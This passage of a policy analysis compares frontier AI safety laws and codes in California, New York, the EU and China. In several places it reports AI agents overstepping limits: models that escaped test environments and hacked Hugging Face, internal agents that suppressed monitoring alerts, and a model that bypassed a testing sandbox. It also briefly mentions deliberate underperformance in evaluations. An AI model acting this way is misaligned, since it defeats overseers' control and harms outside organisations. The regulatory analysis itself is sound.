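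If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary every year. Only a handful of companies train models of this size, so the office may struggle to include much detail without revealing the company involved.

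SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who reports through it monthly updates, and pass the reports to their directors every quarter. These rules cover fewer people than SB 1047 would have, but METR points out that California's general employment law protects other employees who report a breach of SB 53 to the government.

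A large developer that breaks the rules on publication, honesty or incident reporting, or fails to follow its framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no penalty under that clause for failing to do so. The maximum is also modest, at 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. SB 1047 would instead have tied the maximum to the cost of a model's training compute.

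### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. It allowed fines of up to $30 million but had no protections for whistleblowers, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the New York bill for requiring safety protocols to be reasonable. That requirement would have let a court examine the quality of a company's policy as well as whether the company followed it.

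Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Her office announced maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York largely into line with California. The remaining differences are mostly in detail and speed.

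| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | Describes the company's approach to ten subjects | Similar, but in more detail |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Disclose within 24 hours | Disclose within 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |

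A developer that discovers an incident at noon on Monday 4 January 2027 would have until Thursday 7 January to report it to New York and until 19 January to report it to California. The same companies fall under both laws, so they will probably prepare for the shorter deadline everywhere. An early report is likely to contain more mistakes, but it gives officials a chance to warn other companies while the danger continues.

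Other legislatures have taken up the same approach. Illinois added an annual independent audit, and CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a congressional discussion draft called the Great American AI Act closely follows the state laws on frontier models. If Congress passed a version that preempted those laws, the framework duty could survive while the states lost their power to enforce it or add to it.

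### What the statutes leave to the companies

SB 53 specifies who must comply, who enforces the law and what the penalty is, but each company decides what triggers its duty to act and much of what that duty requires. The developer in the virus example could lawfully promise to act when its model doubles a novice's progress, triples it, or produces "a significant increase". Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that an earlier version of the bill prescribed no particular standards for the companies' plans, and the final text did not add any.

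Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that a company could write in its framework that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. The statute would not forbid this, though investors and customers would probably object. Brookings is more favourable. It describes the annual updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports as a continuous feedback loop, and argues that the definition of catastrophic risk creates a duty of care that courts can evaluate. Brookings is right about the feedback, since regulators will see changes that a single licensing decision would miss. But its claim about a duty of care goes too far. The legislature wrote in its findings that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the operative sections impose no such duty.

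Test methods were still changing quickly, which gave legislators a reason to leave these choices open. The approach depends on companies setting themselves reasonably demanding terms, and two 2025 studies give some evidence on whether they do.

In December 2025 Stelling, Murray and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored the frameworks of twelve companies. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries, grouped into risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. Much of the shortfall therefore came from measures that at least one competitor had already adopted. Almost no company set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate, or specified the capabilities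 at which it would pause development.

The low scores are partly due to the standard the study chose. Aviation and nuclear power can calculate a tolerable risk from long accident records, which AI lacks. The study also graded documents, not practices, so a company with careful engineers but a thin framework would have scored badly. But SB 53 was about to make those documents binding, and a court cannot enforce a threshold that a framework does not state.

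*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping eight promises they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was only a little over half. On the promise to secure model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

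A zero in this study means that a company disclosed nothing relevant, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. A high score does not guarantee safety either. OpenAI had the best score eleven months before its models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. The same limit applies to SB 53, which mostly compels disclosure. The study does support the case for a statute in one respect, since outsiders could not confirm about half of what these companies had promised.

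### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the promise to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. The new policy replaced the pledge with a published roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports.

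SB 53 had been in force for almost two months, but it probably did not apply to the pledge. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet the statute's requirements, and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company can therefore keep its more ambitious promises outside the document that the law makes binding. The ban on misleading statements would still cover those promises, but it does not stop a company from changing them.

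The law would have made only a limited difference even if the pledge had been in the statutory framework. While the pledge stood, Anthropic would have broken the law by training a model without adequate safeguards, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. To escape the duty, it would have needed to adopt a new framework and publish it with a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the statute sets no standard for the justification. The statute also doesn't make clear whether a company could change its framework, act on the new version the next day and publish it four weeks later.

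A law that requires a company to follow its own safety policy holds it to its current promises but does not prevent it from replacing them with weaker ones. Companies need some of this flexibility because early thresholds will often turn out to be badly drawn, and a law that locked companies into their promises would encourage them to promise very little. A legislature could still require advance notice of a weaker commitment, or make the old framework apply to any model already in training. Either rule would prevent a company from abandoning a safeguard just as a test result was about to trigger it.

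### Putting SB 53 into practice

California's agencies now have to settle several questions the law leaves open. In a November 2026 Carnegie study, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues identify three early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years: which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort information about incidents. Events in 2026 had already tested the last two.

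In February, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for any model with that rating. OpenAI disputed the claim, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The Attorney General's office told Nolan only that it was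 committed to enforcing state law.

If a company can decide after a release what its own ambiguous promise meant, the duty to comply does little to constrain it. California could ask for more precise frameworks, but attackers could learn from a very precise framework what a company does not test for. The Attorney General could instead ask a court to read ambiguous wording against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts. No court has yet decided whether that approach applies to a safety framework.

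The state concluded that the Hugging Face attack in July did not meet SB 53's threshold for incident reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That conclusion is understandable given the law's text, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The closest reportable category is deception by a model, but that clause excludes tests designed to produce the behaviour and requires a materially greater catastrophic risk. One could argue that the exclusion should not apply because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not escape. But a reporting rule that depends on such an argument is a poor way to learn about near misses.

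SB 1047 might have covered the incident, since it applied to models that acted in ways no user had requested if this increased the risk of critical harm. Senator Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed it. OpenAI itself asked for a broader law in August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes a post in which the company proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Such a rule would apply to the model's conduct whether or not anyone was hurt.

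Singer, Ziosi and colleagues likewise conclude that California must make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and that it needs a stronger system for evaluating models and a response to recursive self-improvement. Quarterly summaries of internal risk may be too slow to deal with recursive self-improvement. The legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws, the first statutes on safety frameworks, seem to share the worry about speed. In September, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they asked the leading developers to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with independent verification, because progress would probably outrun government action. The agreement would be another voluntary commitment, but it would bind competitors together and so answer Anthropic's objection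 to pausing alone.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's first major enforcement action over frontier AI safety relied on much older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month, and sued on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's announcement of the subpoena, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), stated that the department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

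IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims. The first is that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about its safety and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that its testing was a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53, though the Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices, so a claim under it can be based on violations of other statutes. SB 53 leaves duties under other laws intact, so OpenAI could not defend itself simply by showing that it complied with SB 53.

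The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. The state is seeking court orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. The fines are smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. A court would have to find 400 violations by one defendant to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53. However, violations of the Unfair Competition Law can number in the thousands when a company misleads many people.

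Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, investigators with a subpoena learned of some 50 incidents that had not been made public after a year of disclosure law. The figure comes from the state's account of what OpenAI told it, and the incidents were not necessarily attacks on outsiders. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta also argues the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew that the models were dangerous and that the testing environment had flaws. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds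 that the complaint cites OpenAI's own October report that internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. This is partly true, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during tests. But it would be a weak defence to the claim about misleading statements, which depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own precautions. No court had ruled on either claim when the state filed the suit, and California appears to have announced no penalty under SB 53 since the law took effect.

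## The EU code of practice: experts write the detail of a statute

California's SB 53 leaves each developer to decide how it will measure danger and what it will do in response. The European Union's AI Act also states its duties broadly, but independent experts have written a code of practice that supplies much of the detail. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the Act applies to them either way.

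### From the Act to the code

Article 51 of the AI Act sets out which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", using the compute threshold and the European Commission's power to designate other models. Article 55 lists the duties of the companies that provide those models. Under Article 56, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, must encourage codes of practice on how to meet those duties.

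Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the models.

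Article 55(1), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives providers four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on.

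A developer could not tell from this list how many tests to run, which results should stop a release, or how many days amount to undue delay. Legislators wrote this part of the Act in a hurry. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT appeared the following year. In a November 2023 paper, the French, German and Italian governments opposed untested rules for such models and suggested mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. The final text combined binding duties with a voluntary code, an idea that apparently came from that paper.

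The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the duties apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The code therefore matters most to American developers.

### How the experts drafted it

The AI Office invited participants in July 2024 and set up four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models. The other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance, but only for models with systemic risk. The Office appointed unpaid experts to chair the groups and write the text. Thirteen of them produced the final code.

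Nine of the thirteen wrote the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Several had also written research that legislators were already using. Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report*. Markus Anderljung was lead author on *Frontier AI Regulation* and worked with Schuett on the study of how specific AI law should be. Marta Ziosi later helped lead the Carnegie study on putting SB 53 into practice.

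The AI Office received 427 submissions in its opening consultation, and nearly 1,000 people attended the first meeting. The chairs then published three drafts and took written and oral comments on each. The first, in November 2024, had 36 pages. The second, a month later, had 66 and added performance indicators. In March 2025 the chairs split the text into separate sections on transparency, copyright and safety, with 16 commitments on systemic risk. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes these changes as refinements that kept the code's objectives. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. It has ten commitments on systemic risk and no performance indicators, and its safety chapter has 40 pages, down from 61 in the third draft.

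The chairs did not have to work by consensus, as the committees that write European technical standards do. They could adopt rules that most participants disliked, and in some places they did. But the code would have no effect unless companies signed it and both the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate. The AI Office also gave the chairs legal advice. In the second draft, it inserted a note suggesting that the chairs' material on the meaning of "systemic risk" might belong in the Office's own guidelines.

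It is hard to establish who was responsible for any particular change. The chairs signed confidentiality declarations that prevent them from revealing details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's permission.

### From safety framework to release

Suppose a company that has signed the code is training a model that might help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The company must adopt a safety framework that sets out when it will test the model during development, which results would show that the risk had reached a higher tier, and what safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate in the framework when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it.

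Next, the company identifies the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, drawing on examples that include discrimination and risks to privacy, the environment and democratic processes, and decide which are systemic. This partly answers the complaint that attention to catastrophe crowds out attention to present harm, though a company could consider discrimination and conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of it.

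Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Under this definition, a company has to consider failures that people might still be able to stop. The UN panel's later definition is similar.

The company then analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how the harm could happen, and estimating its probability and severity. Testers must try to draw out at least as much capability as someone likely to misuse the model could, and must use methods that reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Samwald and colleagues suggest that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

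The company compares the results with its risk tiers. In the virus example, its framework might require extra safeguards once the model doubles a novice's progress. The code requires a safety margin to allow for weak tests and later improvements to the model, so the company might act when progress reaches 1.7 times the normal level. These numbers are illustrative. The code requires measurable tiers but leaves the company to choose and justify the levels.

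If the company decides that the risk is unacceptable, it must stop developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk. It may have to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market. This resembles SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, except that under the code the company applies criteria it wrote itself.

The code gives companies a choice of safeguards, such as filtering the model's answers or limiting access to vetted users, as long as the safeguards can withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. It is more prescriptive about security. Companies must encrypt model weights, record everywhere they store them, check the backgrounds of people with access and isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves elsewhere. A company can replace a measure with another that achieves the same aim. The security commitment does not apply to a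 model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

Independent evaluators must also assess the model before release. The company can skip this step if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed the process, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must treat the lack of outside testing as a reason for extra caution. After release, it must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and must not retaliate if they publish unwelcome findings. The California Report recommended similar protection for evaluators.

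By the time it releases the model, the company must send the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would make that explanation no longer hold. The report must include the test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official can use these samples to check whether a low score came from a safe model or a badly run test. If a company acting in good faith provides a shorter report first, the AI Office may let it send the full one up to 15 business days late.

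The public gets less information than the regulator. A company has to publish summaries of its framework and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove commercially sensitive material. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks in every case. The EU's regulator sees more of a company's evidence than California's does, but journalists and researchers may see less than they would under SB 53.

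### Incident reports

The code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines that depend on the harm. Each deadline starts on the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| Result of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
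| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company that learned of a serious cybersecurity breach on 1 September would have to report it by 6 September. It would then send updates at least every four weeks until it had dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The five-day rule appears to cover an event like the Hugging Face attack, which California decided was not reportable under SB 53. The rule applies even if nobody is hurt. The code applies the reporting commitment to a model's whole life cycle, including development before release, which counters an objection a company might raise that the Act does not cover a model it is still testing.

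### Which commitments came from safety research

The clearest borrowing is in the security section. Samwald and colleagues cite RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights as guidance that companies can measure themselves against. They also say a company must plan for attacks by about ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to 1 million euros and no existing access to the company. This description closely follows one of the attacker categories in RAND's report, with dollars changed to euros.

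The framework commitment follows the model that METR proposed in 2023 and companies adopted at Seoul, but it requires more than most of them had promised. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, another version of their study of twelve companies, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found gaps besides the lack of measurable risk limits. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks not yet identified, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero.

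The code addresses each of these gaps. It requires measurable tiers and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. A company can meet the code's governance commitment by putting an executive who does not run research or products in charge of monitoring risk. The company must also record every change to its framework, with the reason for it, and give that record to the AI Office. Some of these ideas are older than AI safety research, since Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from other high-risk industries.

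### What a signature is worth

*Article 55* offers companies several ways to show that they have met their duties, with different legal effects.

| What the company does | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| Follows a harmonised standard | A presumption that it complies with the duties the standard covers |
| Signs and follows the code | It may rely on the code to show compliance, but gets no presumption |
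| Neither | It must show that it complies by adequate alternative means, which the Commission assesses |

If a company had followed a harmonised standard for its virus test, the Commission would have to overcome a presumption in the company's favour to find the test too weak. A company that had followed only the code could offer that as evidence, but the Commission could still find that it had failed to assess the risk properly. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. When they published the code, the Commission had not yet asked the European standards bodies for a harmonised standard on these duties.

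If a company broke a commitment in the code, the Commission would still have to show that the company had infringed the Act. However, a company that ignored the code would have lost its main evidence of compliance. Under SB 53, by contrast, a large developer violates the statute if it fails to follow its own framework.

The AI Office and the AI Board judged the code adequate on 1 August 2025, a day before the duties began to apply. Lawyers could still disagree about whether this was enough for companies to rely on the code, because Article 56 also let the Commission approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU. The European Parliament and the Council settled the question in July 2026 by adopting the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act (Council of the EU, 2026). It confirms that companies can rely on a code that the AI Office and the Board have judged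 adequate, and it removes the Commission's power to approve one by implementing act. Signatories gain certainty, but the Commission loses a power it might have used to hold every company to the code.

By April 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the other signatories are small firms, and the safety chapter probably does not apply to them. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

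Meta declined to sign the voluntary code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has all four duties for any model with systemic risk that it offers in the EU. It could, for example, submit its own framework and test results and argue that they achieve as much as the code would. The Commission has indicated that it will mainly check whether signatories keep their commitments, while companies that haven't signed can expect more requests for information.

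### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties had applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. From 2 August 2026 it could demand information, obtain access to a model or order its recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's separate rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but did not delay the Commission's enforcement powers over these models.

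The Commission's first binding requests for information rest on Article 91 of the Act. Such a request lets the AI Office examine a company's evidence before accusing the company of anything. Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company that fails to answer or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even if the model is safe. It can also fine a company that refuses access to a model, disobeys an order or breaches its duties under the Act. In each case, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

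The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros could face a fine of up to 600 million euros, whereas the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, whatever the company's size. The Commission must take account of commitments made under the code when it sets the amount, so signing the code may reduce both the chance of a fine and its size.

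Before it fines a company, the Commission must disclose its preliminary findings and hear the company's response. The company can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. These steps take time, so a fine within a few months of August 2026 would have been surprisingly fast.

### Objections to the code

Critics object that the companies had privileged access to the people writing their rules. The AI Office invited model providers to dedicated workshops with the chairs. Other participants met the chairs mainly in plenary sessions, where only a few could speak, though the chairs could also meet anyone who asked. Defenders usually reply that Article 56 gives providers a larger role than civil society groups, and that providers know the technology best. Both points are true, but the providers' greater knowledge is also the reason for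 concern, because other participants could do little to check what companies told the chairs about cost and feasibility. The confidentiality declarations make it even harder to find out how much influence the workshops had.

The drafts only partly support the charge that the chairs weakened the code. Ten commitments can contain as much as 16 if the chairs merged some of them. But removing the performance indicators made it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company had complied, and the condition on publishing summaries gives companies a reason to publish little. The members of the European Parliament who led its work on the Act acknowledged "intense lobbying" but called the result a compromise that kept the core protections. The final text includes a release decision, outside evaluation and short reporting deadlines, none of which SB 53 requires in the same form.

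Legal uncertainty is harder to dismiss. The code repeatedly requires methods that are "appropriate" or "state of the art", and it defines the state of the art as going beyond accepted best practice. A company's obligations may therefore grow when a competitor develops a better test, and neither the company nor the AI Office can predict by how much. Samwald and colleagues reply that companies should read the commitments in light of their purpose, because AI develops too quickly for a fixed text. Schuett and colleagues recommended a similar approach, a broad duty under close supervision. This approach depends on the AI Office having enough experts to judge what companies submit.

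The Commission responds to complaints about cost by saying that the code reduces the administrative burden. It is comparing the code with other ways of proving compliance, so the claim does not address objections to the duties themselves. The code does provide some relief by letting small companies write shorter reports and any company reuse earlier assessments that still apply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the safety chapter may also shape expectations outside Europe. If it does, large developers could use much of the same work in several countries.

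Another objection is about who made the rules. Most of the chairs worked at institutions outside the EU, including Stanford, Oxford and Montréal, and nobody held a formal vote on the text. The AI Board's approval gives the code some democratic backing, since the Board represents elected governments. But the member states had little part in writing the code, because the Board was only just starting work when drafting began.

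## China: expert frameworks and national standards

The experts who wrote the EU's code were adding detail to duties that the AI Act had already imposed. China has no general AI statute, although the State Council, the country's cabinet, included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. Chinese experts have therefore written much of the detail first, in voluntary frameworks and technical standards that regulators can use later.

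### How expert advice gains force

A Chinese research group that wants a law needs the attention of the party leadership, a ministry or a standards committee, whereas a Californian group can sponsor a bill. The leadership sets broad priorities. In July 2024, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI" (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China*). In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should establish systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

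Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed that session, warned in July 2025 that self-improving AI could escape human control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that month's World AI Conference. Someone with this concern therefore had access to the leadership, but his warning does not show that he raised it at the briefing.

Ministries turn priorities into rules. The main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the internet. It guides much of the AI work of TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which brings in research institutes, universities and companies to draft technical documents. Alibaba and Huawei, for example, contributed to the committee's 2025 AI safety framework. Companies thus help write standards they may later have to meet, which raises the same concern as the model providers' workshops with the chairs of the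 EU code.

### Three voluntary documents

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework came from outside government. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published it in July 2025 for developers of general-purpose models. Developers who follow it predict a model's capabilities before training, test the model before release and monitor it afterwards.

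Developers compare the results with two kinds of threshold. A "red line" marks an unacceptable outcome, and a "yellow line" gives early warning of one. The framework sets thresholds for biological threats, cyberattacks and loss of control. In biology, a model crosses one red line if it lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. Testers look for signs of this by asking the model questions about hazardous knowledge and laboratory skills. As a model approaches a yellow line, the developer should strengthen safeguards and oversight before continuing. If it crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict further development or release.

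*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) presented the idea of a yellow line as a complement to policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Shanghai AI Laboratory then tested models in seven risk areas. It reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) that no model had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none had crossed it for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. These results predate an August 2026 incident in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a testing sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

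Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which China's state-backed AI Industry Alliance organised, in December 2024. They promised to assess models before releasing them, to keep checking them through adversarial testing and alignment checks, and to fix vulnerabilities promptly. These promises do not mention loss of control. A July 2025 revision added a promise to assess the risk that people would abuse AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

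The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the Chinese commitments closely resemble the Seoul commitments. Companies have been slow to publish evidence that they keep either set. A Concordia AI survey found that three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but did not disclose the results. By December 2025, none of the three Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had published the promised safety framework. Worldwide, eight of the twenty signatories had not published one.

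The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 has more official standing. TC260 and China's national computer emergency response team published it in September 2025 as non-binding guidance for the whole AI industry. It divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those from its use, and wider effects on society. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* identifies a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them as the main changes from the 2024 edition. The grade depends on where people use a system, how widely they use it and how capable it is.

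The framework's 2024 edition raised the possibility that AI might one day obtain resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. Version 2.0 added that a sudden leap in intelligence could precede this, and made preventing loss of control a governance principle. An expert interpretation on the CAC's website related the principle to threats to human survival. But "loss of control" has other meanings in Chinese policy. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework also expresses concern about open-source misuse. The framework warns, for example, about losing control of knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which is a risk of misuse by people. Counting how often official texts use the phrase would therefore overstate their concern with rogue AI.

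| Document | Addressed to | What it asks | Does it name loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (July 2025) | Developers of general-purpose models | Test models against yellow and red lines, and add safeguards or restrict release | Yes, with thresholds |
| AI Safety Commitments (December 2024) | The companies that signed | Test before and after release, and fix vulnerabilities | Not in the promises on testing and repair |
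| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | The AI industry, including developers, service providers and users | Grade risks and apply matching safeguards | Yes, as a risk and in a principle |

### How a recommended standard becomes binding in practice

Chinese national standards labeled "GB" are mandatory, and those labeled "GB/T" are recommended. Under the Standardization Law, companies may not sell products or services that fail a mandatory standard, while the state only encourages them to follow recommended ones. TC260's frameworks and practice guidelines have less formal weight than either type of standard. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* points out that a May 2026 guideline creates no new rules.

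Even a recommended standard can determine whether a company may launch a product. The CAC's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, are a binding regulation. Article 17 requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register with the regulator. Article 4 sets broad goals, such as upholding "core socialist values" and avoiding discrimination, but gives no method for testing whether a service meets them.

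A recommended standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, supplies the method. Registration then works roughly as follows:

1. The company documents the source of its training data, the rules its staff followed when labelling the data, and its plan for monitoring the service.
2. It tests the model for 31 risks, which cover content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability.
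3. It gives the results to the regulator, which decides whether to register the service.

Suppose the standard required acceptable answers to 90 per cent of the test questions and a chatbot managed 88 per cent. The company would not be breaking the Standardization Law, but it would probably not get the registration it needs to offer the chatbot to the public lawfully. The regulation provides the authority, enforcer and sanction for a test set by the recommended standard. Chinese companies take such approval seriously, and in 2023 they delayed chatbot launches for months while the CAC finished the Interim Measures.

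None of this testing is designed to detect catastrophic capabilities. An early version of the requirements, from February 2024, told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. TC260 left those risks out of its first draft when it began turning the document into a national standard, which carries more legal weight.

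### A proposal to test for catastrophic risk before registration

Zhang and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in November 2025, want to put those risks back. Registration would also require a developer to maintain a "frontier safety policy", their term for a safety framework, and its model to pass tests for dangerous capabilities. The policy would have to identify several thresholds beyond the model's present abilities and state which safeguards would apply at each. Developers could use Shanghai AI Laboratory's existing test suite and report the results. They leave open whether companies should choose their own thresholds, as under California's SB 53, or the government should set them.

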